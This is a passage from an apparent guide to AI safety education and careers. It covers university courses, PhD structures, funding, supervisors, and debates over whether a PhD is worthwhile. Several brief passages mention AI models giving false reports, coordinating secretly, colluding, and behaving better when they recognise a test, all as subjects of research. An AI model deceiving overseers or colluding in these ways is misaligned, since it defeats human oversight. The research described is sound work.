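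Tan and colleagues designed the course after reading public syllabi and course pages from Japan and abroad. They found that the leading foreign courses shared three parts: how models work, how they fail, and how to test them. Japanese courses focused more on ethics and general knowledge of AI. The researchers call their review illustrative rather than exhaustive. It probably exaggerates the difference between countries, because most of the foreign courses were well-known safety courses, while the Japanese examples included one on AI and social justice, a subject that wouldn't normally involve technical testing.

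Their ratings of technical practice are also rough. They rated the technical practice in Stanford's course as required and substantial, though a student there can write a literature review for the final project. In one place they said Princeton's seminar includes coding projects, and in another that it has little or no technical practice. A student choosing between these courses should read the current syllabuses.

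### Why students' own reports are weak evidence

In the Shibaura survey, students rated how far they had achieved the goals of understanding machine learning, knowing its applications, and reasoning about ethics and safety. For each goal, 16 of the 19 respondents chose one of the top two ratings. The remaining 16 students in the class didn't respond, so the true share who achieved the safety goal could be anywhere from 46 percent, if none of them did, to 91 percent, if all of them did. Satisfied students may be more willing to fill in a survey, so the true share could easily be below the reported 84 percent.

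The answers to the three questions were also very similar. On each, one student was neutral and two chose the lowest rating. Tan and colleagues think that students' confidence about safety grew along with their technical knowledge. But students who liked the course may have rated everything highly, in which case all three questions measured their general opinion of it.

Even if every student answers honestly, an end-of-course survey measures only how much they feel they have learned. Someone who has never heard of reward hacking will feel well informed after one lecture on it, while a student who has spent a month failing to replicate a paper may feel less competent than when she started, though she has probably learned more about research. The survey also can't separate what the course taught from what students already knew.

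A short test before and after the course would be more informative. The instructor could give students a description of a flawed experiment, such as one that tests a model on questions it saw in training, and ask them to find the flaws. Someone who doesn't know when each answer was written would then mark them. Tan and colleagues had no such test but propose adding one.

Harvard could learn even more because it has far more applicants than places. In 2025 it chose students partly by homework score, so those who got in would probably have done better even without the course. If 140 applicants were good enough for 70 places, the staff could instead choose among them by lottery and check two years later how many in each group were doing safety research. If 21 of those who got in were doing it, compared with 14 of those who didn't get in, the difference of 10 percentage points would be encouraging.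 It could still be due to chance, so Harvard would need to combine several years of results.

### How many universities offer a course

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of universities that teach AI safety. The nearest thing is in *About This Course*, where the instructor of a winter 2024 alignment course wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the fifth regular course on the subject at a major university. Three of the earlier four had started within the previous six months. The instructor gave no method for the count and could easily have missed courses at less prominent universities or under other names.

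The number is certainly higher now. Harvard, Stanford, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, UC San Diego and Utah have offered at least one AI safety course. So have the University of Massachusetts, which scheduled *Computer Science 690S* (2026) for autumn 2026, and UC Santa Barbara, which listed *AI Alignment* (2026) for the winter. That makes at least nine American universities, and there may be more because this count includes only courses that are easy to find.

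An accurate count of AI safety courses would first require a definition of what qualifies. Stanford lists ten courses under AI safety, but judging by their titles, at least six are about robots, navigation or control systems, so someone counting only courses on advanced AI would leave most of them out. An accurate count would also require checking that each course ran that year, since course pages often stay online after the teaching stops.

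Estimating how many research universities offer AI safety courses wouldn't be an enormous job. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* describes a 2024 master's thesis whose author counted AI courses by hand at a random sample of 80 research universities and found that the most common number was three. A student could search a similar sample for safety courses. If 20 of the 80 universities had one, the best estimate for all research universities would be 25 percent, with a plausible range of about 15 to 35 percent.

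### Too few teachers and too much preparation

Many universities have trouble staffing even their ordinary AI courses. According to Cowit and colleagues, 95 percent of the 56 large American computing departments that replied to the 2024 survey described earlier named a lack of available teachers as the main obstacle to offering more AI courses. Only 34 percent had offered more than two different undergraduate AI courses that year. Departments with this shortage are unlikely to spare a professor for a safety seminar.

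An earlier CSET study examined the popular explanation that technology companies lure professors away and new PhDs no longer want academic jobs. It found little evidence that departures to industry had distorted the academic job market. A growing share of PhD graduates did go to industry, but the number taking university jobs each year had stayed about the same. CSET put more of the blame on universities for not creating enough new teaching posts to keep up with student demand, perhaps partly because of tight budgets. It also acknowledged that it couldn't be certain a shortage existed.

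The educators whom Cowit and colleagues interviewed in 2025 put more of the blame on industry. They said that, especially at smaller universities far from technology centres, competition for staff was fierce and new colleagues soon left for better-paid work. These are impressions rather than hiring data, but they are more recent than the CSET figures. Both accounts could be right, since a department may have too few posts and still struggle to fill them. Whether more posts or higher salaries would help a university more depends on whether it lacks vacancies or good candidates who will accept the pay.

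Finding someone to teach safety is even harder, because an AI lecturer may never have studied it. *About This Course* notes that many of the field's basic ideas are scattered across the internet in forms that are difficult to absorb or evaluate. Without a textbook like those available for linear algebra, an AI safety lecturer has to choose the readings, check which results have held up and write assignments that work on current models.

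Lecturers have to redo much of this work the next year. Harvard's homework zero was based on research published only months earlier, and one student praised Barak for assigning papers that had appeared that same week. Another complained that Barak had changed topics and readings less than a week before class. A course can't be completely up to date and also have its reading list fixed in September. Universities give lecturers little reason to do the extra work. Participants in the discussions led by Cowit and colleagues said that promotion depends mainly on grants and publications, and that they often had to update courses at weekends or in the summer without pay.

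Sharing materials saves some of this effort. Harvard has published its syllabus, most of its lectures and its grading guides. Rinberg expects later versions of the course to need less staff time because the structure now exists. But another university would still need staff who can explain why a student's experiment failed.

### What funders offer

Modest funding is available for new courses. A grant-maker at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, commented on Rinberg's account that the organisation would be excited to see more universities run the seminar. Professors and graduate students at research universities can apply using a form, and the funder "may be able to help with administrative costs". It doesn't promise to cover salaries for a lecturer or four teaching assistants.

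Such a grant would be most useful where a professor is willing to teach the course but needs money for computing, visiting speakers or a teaching assistant, and less useful in a department with nobody to teach it. CSET suggests the federal government could fund the hiring of professors, encourage companies to support university teaching and give universities more access to public computing resources. Company support raises the same conflict of interest as Barak's job. Harvard's students received free credits for OpenAI's models, which saves money but also makes those models the easiest to study.

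### Telling research training from a survey of topics

A student choosing a course should check whether she can pass it without running an experiment. Stanford's course allows this if she writes a literature review, but Harvard's requires an experiment. The answer is usually in the assessment rules rather than the list of topics, because a lecture on interpretability and a lab on activation patching can look the same in a weekly schedule. A survey course without experiments may be the better choice for a student who is heading for governance work or still deciding whether safety interests her.

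A student choosing a course should also check how long its research project lasts and who chooses the question. A month is enough to replicate a result and try a variation, but rarely enough to discover that the question was a bad one and start again, which is how researchers learn to choose better questions. A proposal deadline in the middle of the course is a good sign, especially if staff comment on the proposal before students begin the main experiment.

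A prospective student can ask former students how much feedback they got, and whether anyone read their code or pointed out a missing comparison, since a grade and a friendly sentence won't teach much. She can also estimate how much time staff have for each project. If one instructor and one assistant supervise 30 group projects and each has three hours a week for meetings, each group gets about 12 minutes a week.

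Past student projects, which Harvard and some other universities put online, are the best evidence of how well a course teaches research. A student choosing a course could read two or three and look for a clear question, a comparison that could have proved the project's claim wrong, and an honest account of what didn't work. For example, a project claiming that a new prompt reduces deception should count false reports with and without the prompt, on the same tasks and over enough trials to rule out luck. If none of the projects includes a comparison like that, the course probably offers little training in research.

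## How a machine learning PhD is organised, supervised and funded

A PhD gives a student years for research, compared with a month or two for a project in a safety course. Very few PhDs have AI in their title. The Computing Research Association surveys North American computing departments every year, and its *Artificial Intelligence & Data Science Programs* shows that only four of 136 departments have a separate doctorate in AI. Most people who want a PhD in machine learning therefore enrol in computer science, or sometimes in statistics or engineering, and specialise through the thesis.

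### From the first year to the thesis

The table shows the usual pattern in three countries, though departments vary a lot.

| Stage | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | Courses, often some teaching, and a first research project | Research from the start; some programmes begin with six months or a year of courses | Research from the start, usually as a university employee with some teaching |
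| Main hurdle | Qualifying exam, usually in the second or third year | Progress review, usually after about a year | Often no exam before the thesis |
| Middle years | Papers, a thesis proposal and summer internships | Papers, and perhaps one internship or placement | Papers, alongside teaching or work on the professor's projects |
| End | Thesis and defence, often in the fifth or sixth year | Thesis and a private oral exam, in the third or fourth year | Thesis and oral exam, usually in the third to fifth year |

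In some American departments the qualifying exam is a written test on several subjects, while in others the student presents research and answers questions about it. Students who fail can usually retake the exam once, and students who leave at this stage often leave with a master's degree.

British programmes differ mainly in how much they teach. At the UKRI AI CDT in Decision Making for Complex Systems, which Manchester and Cambridge run together, students spend a year on the fundamentals of machine learning and then three years on research. A traditional British PhD has no taught year and may be shorter. For example, UWE Bristol's *Safety assurance processes for autonomous swarm robotics*, a PhD on how to show that groups of robots are safe, comes with three years of funding, which leaves a student little time to recover from a bad first project.

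In Germany, a professor often hires the student directly, so applying for a PhD is much like applying for a job. The contract may depend on a particular grant, which can determine the topic before the student arrives. The supervisor usually also helps grade the thesis, which supervisors in Britain normally don't do. A student in Germany therefore depends on one person for her salary, her topic and part of her final result, and has more reason to find out about that person before signing.

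In all three countries, machine learning PhD students organise their work around publishing papers. A student might start an experiment in January, submit a paper to a conference in May and get a decision in September. If the reviewers reject it, she revises it and submits it to the next conference, so the paper may appear more than a year after she began. By then, companies may have replaced the models she tested. She can reduce this problem by posting the paper online when she submits it and by choosing a question that will still matter for newer models.

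Internships usually last about three months. They give students access to larger models and codebases than a university has, and let a possible employer see them work. But the company may decide what they work on and whether they can publish it. An American student can fit in two or three internships over five or six years, while a British student with three years of funding may struggle to fit in one.

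### How long it takes and where graduates go

Universities in the United States awarded 1,772 doctorates in computer science in 2024. The median graduate finished at age 30, 5.7 years after starting the doctoral programme and eight years after the bachelor's degree, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. The 5.7 years include any master's degree in the same subject at the same university. A student who plans on five years should therefore consider how she would pay for a sixth.

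In 2025, 109 departments in the United States and Canada awarded 2,198 doctorates in computer science, computer engineering and information, according to the latest Taulbee Survey results in the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*. AI and machine learning were the most common specialties. Among 63 departments that the association has followed since 2020, computer science doctorates rose by 16 percent in a year to a record 1,351, while the number of new students fell by 15 percent to 1,446. Most of the graduates come from the large intakes of 2020 to 2022, so the number of doctorates may not stay this high.

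Competition for places is strong. Departments reported 47,267 applications and 5,955 offers in 2025, about one offer for every eight applications. The true rate is probably somewhat lower, because some departments reported their offers but not their applications. But most people apply to several universities, so an applicant's chance of getting in somewhere is better than one in eight.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares countries using a broader category of PhDs that includes networks and software. In 2023 the United States produced 2,874 PhDs in this category, Britain 1,218 and Germany 1,004. Britain produced about twice as many per head as the United States. The figures exclude China and India.

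The AI Index also reports the first jobs of people with new AI doctorates, which it takes from the Taulbee Survey.

| First job | All computing PhDs from US universities, 2025 | AI PhDs, US and Canada, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 61.7% | 62.7% |
| Academia | 32.2% | 31.6% |
| Government | 2.9% | 2.0% |

Industry's share of new AI PhDs fell sharply between 2022 and 2024, but the number who went there hardly changed, from 280 to 288. The number who took academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI says this challenges the idea that experts are abandoning universities. The trend may already have ended. In the departments that the Computing Research Association tracks, academia's share of all new computing PhDs fell from 40 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025.

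These percentages leave out graduates whose first job the department didn't know, who made up 28 percent of the American total in 2025. Industry's true share could be anywhere from 45 percent, if none of them went there, to 72 percent, if all of them did. Some departments also don't reply to the Taulbee Survey. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) puts its average response rate at 73 percent for American institutions, compared with more than 90 percent for the government survey of graduates behind the 5.7-year figure. Neither survey shows how many graduates work on AI safety.

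### Where safety enters an ordinary PhD

Computer science departments usually require PhD students to take courses in several areas, such as theory, computer systems and AI, but rarely require one on AI safety. Most students who learn about safety during an ordinary PhD do so because their supervisor works on it or because they choose it for their thesis.

A thesis on deception, for example, might consist of three papers. In her second year, the student measures how often five models give false reports on impossible coding tasks. In her third year, she builds a detector for false reports that works on three of the models but not the other two. She spends the next two years finding out why, including eight months on an explanation that turns out to be wrong. A supervisor who knows the subject might realise the explanation was wrong after three months, or know somebody who has already tried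 it.

With a supervisor who worked on medical images, the same student might study whether a model trained at one hospital still works at another. This is robustness research and could save lives. She would learn much of the same mathematics and experimental method, but a team that tests language models for deception would want evidence that she could apply them to that work.

Funding often determines the topic too. Many American students work as research assistants on a supervisor's grant, which pays for a particular project. A supervisor may be happy for a student to study deception but have money only for a project on medical images. A student with her own funding has much more freedom, although she still needs someone able to supervise her.

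On the scale used earlier for AI majors, an ordinary machine learning PhD should score 2 for machine learning and mathematics and 2 for fast experimentation. It should also score 2 for research taste if the student chooses some of her own questions, but no more than 1 if she spends five years carrying out her supervisor's plan. Software engineering usually stays at 1, because few other people depend on the student's code. Knowledge of safety problems could score anywhere from 0 to 2, depending on the thesis. Knowledge of government would normally stay at 0.

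### Three British centres with safety in their training

A Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) is a British programme that funds PhD students in yearly groups and trains them together on one theme. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, or one of its councils funds most of these centres. The centres at York and at King's College London and Imperial College concentrate on safety. Oxford's centre for autonomous systems teaches some of the engineering behind safety work.

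| Centre | Training | Kind of safety | Relevance to frontier models | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| York, Safe AI (SAINTS) | Four years, with much of the first six months taught | Collecting evidence that a system is safe for a particular use | Useful method, but mostly different systems | About 12 students a year |
| King's and Imperial, Safe and Trusted AI | Four years, with group training alongside the thesis | Proving that explicit, rule-based models behave correctly | Limited, though some students test language models | Last funded group started in 2023 |
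| Oxford, Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems | Four years, with about 16 courses in the first | Control and verification of autonomous machines | Strong technical training; the rest depends on the thesis | Still open |

The University of York's centre plans to train 60 students in five yearly groups, the first of which began in September 2024. According to York's *SAINTS CDT*, students can come from computer science, engineering, mathematics, health sciences, law, philosophy or sociology, and those who can't program take a short course before they start. Students can also work for a time with one of the centre's industry or public sector partners. *Doctoral training centre for next generation of safe AI experts*, from Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that works with York on safe autonomy, also mentions placements with regulators and policymakers. York's training therefore covers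 government and how to explain technical matters to non-experts, which ordinary machine learning PhDs tend to neglect.

The centre's main subject is safety assurance, which means building an evidence-backed case that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS* describes one partner, NATS, which runs air traffic control. Suppose NATS wanted to use a program that suggests routes to controllers. The safety team would first write down what the program must never do, such as suggest routes that bring two aircraft too close together. It would then check that the training data include difficult conditions such as storms and closed runways, test the program on cases it hasn't seen, and decide how to monitor it in use. Finally, it would explain how each piece of evidence supports the claim that the program is safe.

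The same approach is useful for frontier models, because companies and governments also have to judge arguments that a model is safe to release. But it is harder to apply to them than to a route-planning program, which has one job and whose designers can list most of the conditions it will meet. A general-purpose model may be used for tasks as different as coding and medical advice, and it may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. York's reading list includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alongside papers on sepsis treatment and legal liability for accidents, so students do meet the wider field. Someone who wants to study deception in language models should still ask whether York has a supervisor for it.

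She may not get a clear answer before she applies, because York tells applicants that they don't need to contact a supervisor and settles research projects only after making offers. This helps people who don't know any academics, but it is risky for anyone with a firm topic in mind. York asks in the application how her interests fit the centre's research themes, and the University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* describes a selection event with an interview, where she could raise the subject. York expected to open the competition for 2027 entry in November or December 2026.

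The King's and Imperial centre specialises in symbolic AI, in which people write down a system's knowledge and rules in an explicit language. The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *PhD programme* argues that developers can verify such models and guarantee that their solutions are correct. For example, if a warehouse robot's behavior depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, a computer can check all 1,024 combinations to verify that the robot stops whenever a person is in front of it.

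That kind of check isn't possible for a language model, because even a vocabulary of only 50,000 words gives about 10^94 possible 20-word prompts. Mathematicians can sometimes prove things about many inputs at once, but their methods work best on much smaller networks and on properties that are easy to state exactly, such as "never enter an occupied aisle". A rule like "never mislead the user" is harder to state exactly. Symbolic methods could still help check the code a model writes or limit what it can do in a larger system. The centre's students have also moved closer to working on current models. In 2025, one of them presented a method for systematically testing how well language models write code (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2025).

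The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) in Safe and Trusted AI no longer seems to admit its own cohorts. UKRI funded five annual cohorts starting in 2019, according to Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence (STAI)*. The centre welcomed the fifth, with 20 students, in October 2023 (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2023). Since then it has advertised "aligned" studentships, in which students join the centre's activities but are funded from elsewhere. Its *Apply Now* page offered one in 2025, on auditing AI assistants that generate articles. Directories still list the centre as active because some of its students haven't finished, so it is worth checking for a current vacancy before applying.

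Oxford's centre has the most intensive teaching. The University of Oxford's *CDT Taught Modules* describes around 16 graduate courses in the first two terms, with lectures in the mornings and practical work in the afternoons. They include machine learning, optimisation, signal processing and control theory, which is the mathematics of keeping a machine on course. Engineers can use control theory to prove, for instance, that a drone will return to its path after a gust of wind. A similar proof for a chatbot would first need a definition of how the chatbot should behave. Oxford has also run a five-day course on AI safety and alignment, but a student's supervisor will affect her research much more than that course will.

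Someone mainly interested in language models might prefer Edinburgh's centre for responsible language technology. The University of Edinburgh's *Applications now open to Responsible NLP Centre for Doctoral Training Studentships* (2025) advertised full funding, money for travel and equipment, and placements with partners. The centre's emphasis on responsible real-world use may be closer to AI ethics than to research on advanced systems, so here too the choice of supervisor matters more than its name.

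### Stipends, public money and visas

PhD students in computing rarely pay their own fees. In the United States, universities waived or reduced tuition for 87 percent of the people who earned computer science doctorates in 2024. British studentships normally cover fees and pay a tax-free stipend for living costs. UKRI's minimum stipend for 2026–27 is £21,000 a year, according to Cambridge's Sensor CDT.

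The main recent change in Britain is the government's *TechExpert* scheme, which adds up to £10,000 a year to the stipends of 500 PhD students. York's safety centre and Oxford's autonomous systems centre both take part, but international students don't qualify. The University of Edinburgh's *TechExpert* (2025), a page about another centre, explains that government bodies set this rule and that the centre has no money to make up the difference. If the top-up lasts for a whole four-year PhD, a student who receives it could get £40,000 more in total than an international student at the same centre. York also has only a limited number of funded places for international students.

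American universities depend heavily on students from abroad. People on temporary visas earned 58 percent of the country's computer science doctorates in 2024. Stanford HAI expects fewer international graduates in the coming years because the federal government has revoked student visas and discouraged foreign students from enrolling. International applications to the departments that the Computing Research Association surveys still rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025. The number of new students has recently fallen despite this interest. Departments may have made fewer offers because of tight budgets, or students may have failed to get visas or chosen other countries, but the survey doesn't distinguish between these causes. International applicants have good reason to ask universities what happens to their place and funding if their visa arrives late.

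### Awards for safety research

The most generous PhD funding award for AI safety has come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants binding regulation of AI. According to its *Technical PhD Fellowships*, the award covers five years of tuition and fees, a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and $10,000 for research costs. The median American computer science PhD takes about eight months longer than five years, but the institute may extend the funding.

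The award is for research on existential safety, which means preventing catastrophes that could end human life or permanently ruin humanity's future. Work on preventing self-driving cars from crashing doesn't qualify unless it is part of a plan to reduce those larger risks. A typical thesis from York or Oxford might therefore fall outside the institute's definition of safety research, even though the university would count it.

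It also requires winners to agree to give half their gross pay to charity if they take a job within two years at a company that is racing to build AI more capable than people and doesn't push for strong regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A researcher with a $300,000 salary would have to donate $150,000 a year, plus half of any shares and bonuses, and the condition sets no end date for the donations.

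The institute wants a research community without financial ties to these companies, and believes that joining one does more harm than good, even on a safety team. Many safety researchers disagree, because the companies have the most advanced models and a large share of the technical jobs. A student who hopes to work at one should read the condition before applying.

Nobody can currently apply because the institute cancelled the autumn 2026 round while it reviews the programme. It has not said when applications will reopen. The programme's page lists 15 past winners, with eight in the class of 2022 and two in the class of 2025, so the programme was never a realistic plan for most students.

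The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on how AI systems and people behave in groups. It chose 14 of 240 applicants, about 6 percent, for its 2026 PhD fellowship, according to *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. One fellow plans to look inside models for the mechanisms that let them coordinate secretly. Another is building a test in which some agents act as bait to see whether the others will collude.

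Winners of the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship get yearly budgets for computing, conferences and well-being, but most don't get a stipend. Only those whom the Cooperative AI Foundation ranked in the top 1 percent of applicants, which would be two or three people, can receive up to $40,000 a year for living costs, for up to three years. The fellowship therefore mostly supplements a PhD that somebody else funds. Several winners had not yet started a PhD when the foundation announced the results. Applications for the next round close on 20 December 2026, according to the foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship*.

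### Computing power

A university group can't train models at the scale that leading companies do, but much safety research doesn't require that. A student can download an open model and test it, examine its internal vectors or train it a little further. The costs still add up. If one further training run takes eight chips for ten hours, and each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the run costs $200. The Future of Life Institute's $10,000 would then pay for 50 runs over the whole PhD, or 37 if the student also spent $2,500 of it on a conference trip.

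Fifty runs are easy to use up. Testing four training methods on three models takes 48, with four runs of each combination to reduce the effect of chance. A student who then finds a mistake in her data has too few runs left to start again. Students with small budgets often sensibly test their ideas on a small model first, but some behavior appears only in larger ones. Research that depends on a company's unreleased models or training data may be impossible without an internship or a collaboration.

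The Taulbee Survey's doctoral results don't cover computing power, so an applicant has to ask each group about it. A group with 32 chips and eight students has four per student, but if the whole department shares those chips, a student may wait days for her turn before a conference deadline. Besides the number of chips, the applicant should ask how long a typical job waited last month, who can jump the queue and whether the supervisor pays for commercial models.

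### How to choose a supervisor

An applicant can begin with papers rather than universities, choosing five or six recent ones she would have liked to write and looking up who supervised their first authors. She can then read several other papers from each group, especially those with a student as first author. If a supervisor's website mentions safety but none of the group's recent papers measures a failure or tests a way to prevent one, the group may have changed how it describes its work more than the work itself.

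She should next find out what happened to former students. A group's website usually lists graduates and leaves out students who quit, but older copies in a web archive show who was there before. If ten people started at least seven years ago and nine have finished, she has little to worry about. If four left without a degree, she should write to one or two of them to ask why, since some may have left for excellent jobs.

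The size of a research group affects how much help a student will get. The median department in the Computing Research Association's long-term sample awards about 0.45 doctorates a year per professor. Those departments have about seven computer science PhD students for every doctorate they award each year, so a typical professor has about three. A professor with 15 students would need 15 hours a week to give each of them an hour. Large groups often have more chips and better contacts, and an experienced postdoc may do much of the daily supervision well. An applicant should find out who that postdoc would be and how long they plan to stay.

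Current students know the most about a supervisor, and they will speak more freely in a private call than in front of that supervisor. Asking them about recent events works better than asking for opinions, since almost anyone will say that their supervisor is supportive.

| Question for a current student | Reassuring answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| When did you last meet alone, and what changed afterwards? | Last week; we dropped an experiment | Nobody can remember a private meeting |
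| Who chose your current question? | I did, after we rejected two others | It came with the grant and can't change |
| What happened the last time a result contradicted the supervisor's earlier work? | We checked it and published it | The project quietly ended |
| Who pays you if the grant runs out? | The department guarantees funding until a stated year | Nobody has asked |
| Did anyone do an internship last year? | Yes, and the supervisor helped to arrange it | The supervisor discourages time away |
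| How does the supervisor decide who is first author? | We agree at the start | Students find out when the paper is finished |

An applicant should talk to at least three of a supervisor's students, including one near the end of the PhD, because one bad answer may reflect a bad week or a personal quarrel. The same complaint from two people who don't work together is much stronger evidence. If a supervisor won't put her in touch with any students, that is a good reason to look elsewhere.

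An applicant should ask a prospective supervisor about their plans for the next five years. A young professor may have more time for students but could move if the university doesn't give them a permanent post. A well-known professor may leave for a company, or already spend half the week at one. The supervisor's contacts also matter to a student who wants a safety job, because the hiring managers MATS interviewed gave most weight to references from people they knew. If no supervisor is both attentive and knowledgeable about safety, an attentive machine learning researcher with a second supervisor from the safety field may be a better choice than a famous safety researcher who isn't available.

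When an applicant needs to ask these questions depends on the country. American departments often make offers before students commit to a supervisor, and some let them try several groups in the first year. In Germany, and in British programmes that admit students to a named project, she needs to ask before she accepts. At York, she can look into likely supervisors in advance but may not know which one she will get. Wherever she goes, she should ask how many students have changed supervisors in the past few years and whether they kept their funding.

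## Deciding whether a PhD is worth doing for AI safety research

A student who starts a PhD in September 2027 and takes the median time for an American computer science doctorate will finish in the spring of 2033. Even the PhD's strongest advocates accept that most jobs in AI safety don't require one. The dispute is mainly about people who want to become research leads, and about whether anyone should train for that long while AI is changing how research works.

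### Training people to choose research questions

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, is the fullest defence of the PhD. It mainly gives the views of Adam Gleave, who did his PhD at Berkeley and founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI. He argues that safety research needs more people who can come up with an agenda and judge which parts of it are worth pursuing, and that PhDs have a better record of producing such people than the alternatives.

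Gleave's argument for doing a PhD is mainly about feedback. Testing a research idea can take six months, so someone working alone finds out about twice a year whether her judgment was good. An experienced supervisor can often tell a PhD student straight away that an idea will fail, and why, so meeting weekly for 40 weeks of the year could give her 40 such assessments. She also learns to predict what other professors, postdocs and senior students would think, and Gleave takes it as a good sign when she begins to disagree with them. Three to five years of funding gives her time to try two or more risky agendas, and her supervisor has a reason to help because her success improves the supervisor's reputation too.

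Gleave thinks independent researchers usually get too little mentoring. He says most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week, and few good researchers will give that much time to someone outside their own group. A research engineer at a company has colleagues to learn from and picks up engineering faster than a PhD student would, but gets little practice in setting a research agenda. Safety nonprofits often have fixed agendas too, and their staff may be too junior to mentor anyone.

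He concedes that anyone who mainly wants to be excellent at running experiments should join a strong engineering team, and that a job at a top safety nonprofit probably beats a PhD in a weak department where nobody works on safety. He also warns that an ordinary PhD won't teach a student to judge whether a result matters. She may learn to predict which new training methods will work without asking whether they would make a dangerous model safer.

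### Applying early to keep the option open

Applying for a PhD is a much smaller commitment than doing one. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* was written for junior researchers who had finished a fellowship, had no firm plans and could start in autumn 2025. Many deadlines fall in mid-December for a start the following September. An applicant therefore has about nine months to find something better, while someone who doesn't apply has to wait another year.

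The author estimates that applications take between a few days and a few weeks of full-time work, and that each university charges about $80. One reader asked two chatbots how long a single application would take, and they estimated 37 to 59 hours. Another reader, who had applied successfully in two weeks, thought this was far too high. References are the slowest part. An applicant usually needs three, preferably from researchers who have supervised her, and it is more considerate to ask them in September than in December.

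A student can also leave a PhD if a better job comes up. The author recommends telling the supervisor about any doubts before accepting a place, because a sudden departure may cause ill feeling and make things harder for other safety researchers. Applying makes less sense for someone who learned from a fellowship that she dislikes research. It is also less useful to an applicant with no research to show, because good programmes will probably reject her.

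### Low impact, little access and isolation

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by someone who began a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany and quit. The author isn't sure how far the arguments apply elsewhere and calls some of them hot takes, but they cover most of what critics of doing a PhD say.

The main complaint about academic safety research is that it rarely changes what anyone does. A student may spend a year on a paper that no company adopts and no official reads, partly because she chose the problem without knowing what was going wrong inside the companies. A company's safety team hears about new failures as they arise and can put solutions directly into use. Universities also have too few chips and too little access to unreleased models to do some research. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 chips, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

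The comparison may be a little unfair to academia, because anyone can see how many papers go unread, while companies seldom disclose the safety projects they abandoned. The argument about information is harder to answer, since students can't study failures they haven't heard about.

The author also thinks PhDs make people unhappy. Students often work alone on hard problems, wait months for any good news, and can lose a year's work when another group publishes first. Gleave and colleagues agree that graduate students' mental health is notoriously bad. They suspect it is about as bad among independent researchers and at some alignment nonprofits, but often better in more structured jobs.

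One reader replied to the German author that anyone who wants to do research should take a PhD place if she can get one, because no other research funding is as easy to get without a doctorate. On this view, a student can deal with most of the drawbacks by choosing her topic shrewdly and joining fellowships and events during the PhD. This approach works well against isolation but helps less if the student's research question requires access to an unreleased model.

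### Whether supervisors teach bad habits

A reader of Gleave's post objected more harshly, arguing that many PhDs teach bad research methods. According to this reader, students learn to write to sound clever and to guard their ideas as private property, and they sometimes have incentives to commit fraud. The reader thought almost any other job would be better preparation for a research career if the only available supervisor worked that way.

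Gleave replied that such groups exist and that applicants should avoid them, but he disagreed about the other jobs. He said that even without an outstanding supervisor, a PhD teaches students basic precautions that he often finds missing from safety research by people without this training. These include comparing a new method with a simple one and repeating an experiment from different random starting points. Suppose a student's detector catches 80 percent of a model's false reports. She hasn't shown that the detector is worth having if asking the model to check its answer catches 78 percent and the detector's score varies between 74 and 85 percent across training runs.

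He added that students also learn from lab mates, postdocs and reviewers, and that he had seen plenty of people with poor supervisors become good researchers. But he conceded that universities may have selected people who would have done well anyway. Both sides relied on personal experience, and both could be right about the same student. She might learn to report uncertainty properly but also to pick only questions that are sure to produce a paper, which is a serious fault in someone who wants to lead research.

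### How long research taste takes to form

Critics and advocates of PhDs both value research taste, so the decision depends partly on how long taste takes to learn. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* distinguishes strategic taste (choosing what to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to go about it). A research engineer makes tactical choices every day but gets much less practice in strategy if her manager chooses the questions.

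Gleave thinks the skills and experience of a research lead typically take about five years to acquire. *Does AI speed up research?* summarises the view of Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who stresses how many examples a researcher has learned from and how much she gets out of each. If he is right, the number of years is only a rough guide. A student who sees her supervisor once a month and finishes two projects might learn less in five years than someone who takes a new idea to a good mentor every week for two years.

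The careers of successful researchers don't settle whether a PhD is worth doing. Most research leads have PhDs, but that may be partly because people who want to lead research are more likely to do one. One German author points out that the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees, but these two cases don't show how many people tried the same route and failed.

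Baig, Joren and Benton tried to measure strategic taste directly in *TASTE*. They asked ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, to score AI-written research proposals. At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Their overall agreement with people outside the pair didn't improve, but it reached 68 percent on judgments they now felt strongly confident about, compared with 59 percent for confident judgments before the discussion.

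The study included few confident judgments, and nobody in it had more than four years of experience, so it can't show whether a full PhD would have helped. But it suggests that a student shouldn't rely too heavily on one supervisor's opinion of an idea, so Gleave's advice to learn how several good researchers think looks sensible. A student can also follow that advice outside a university.

### Whether AI will have taken over the work

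OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Some of the overall increase may have come from researchers giving the agents different tasks. Even the longer tasks would take a person no more than a working day, while a thesis takes thousands of hours.

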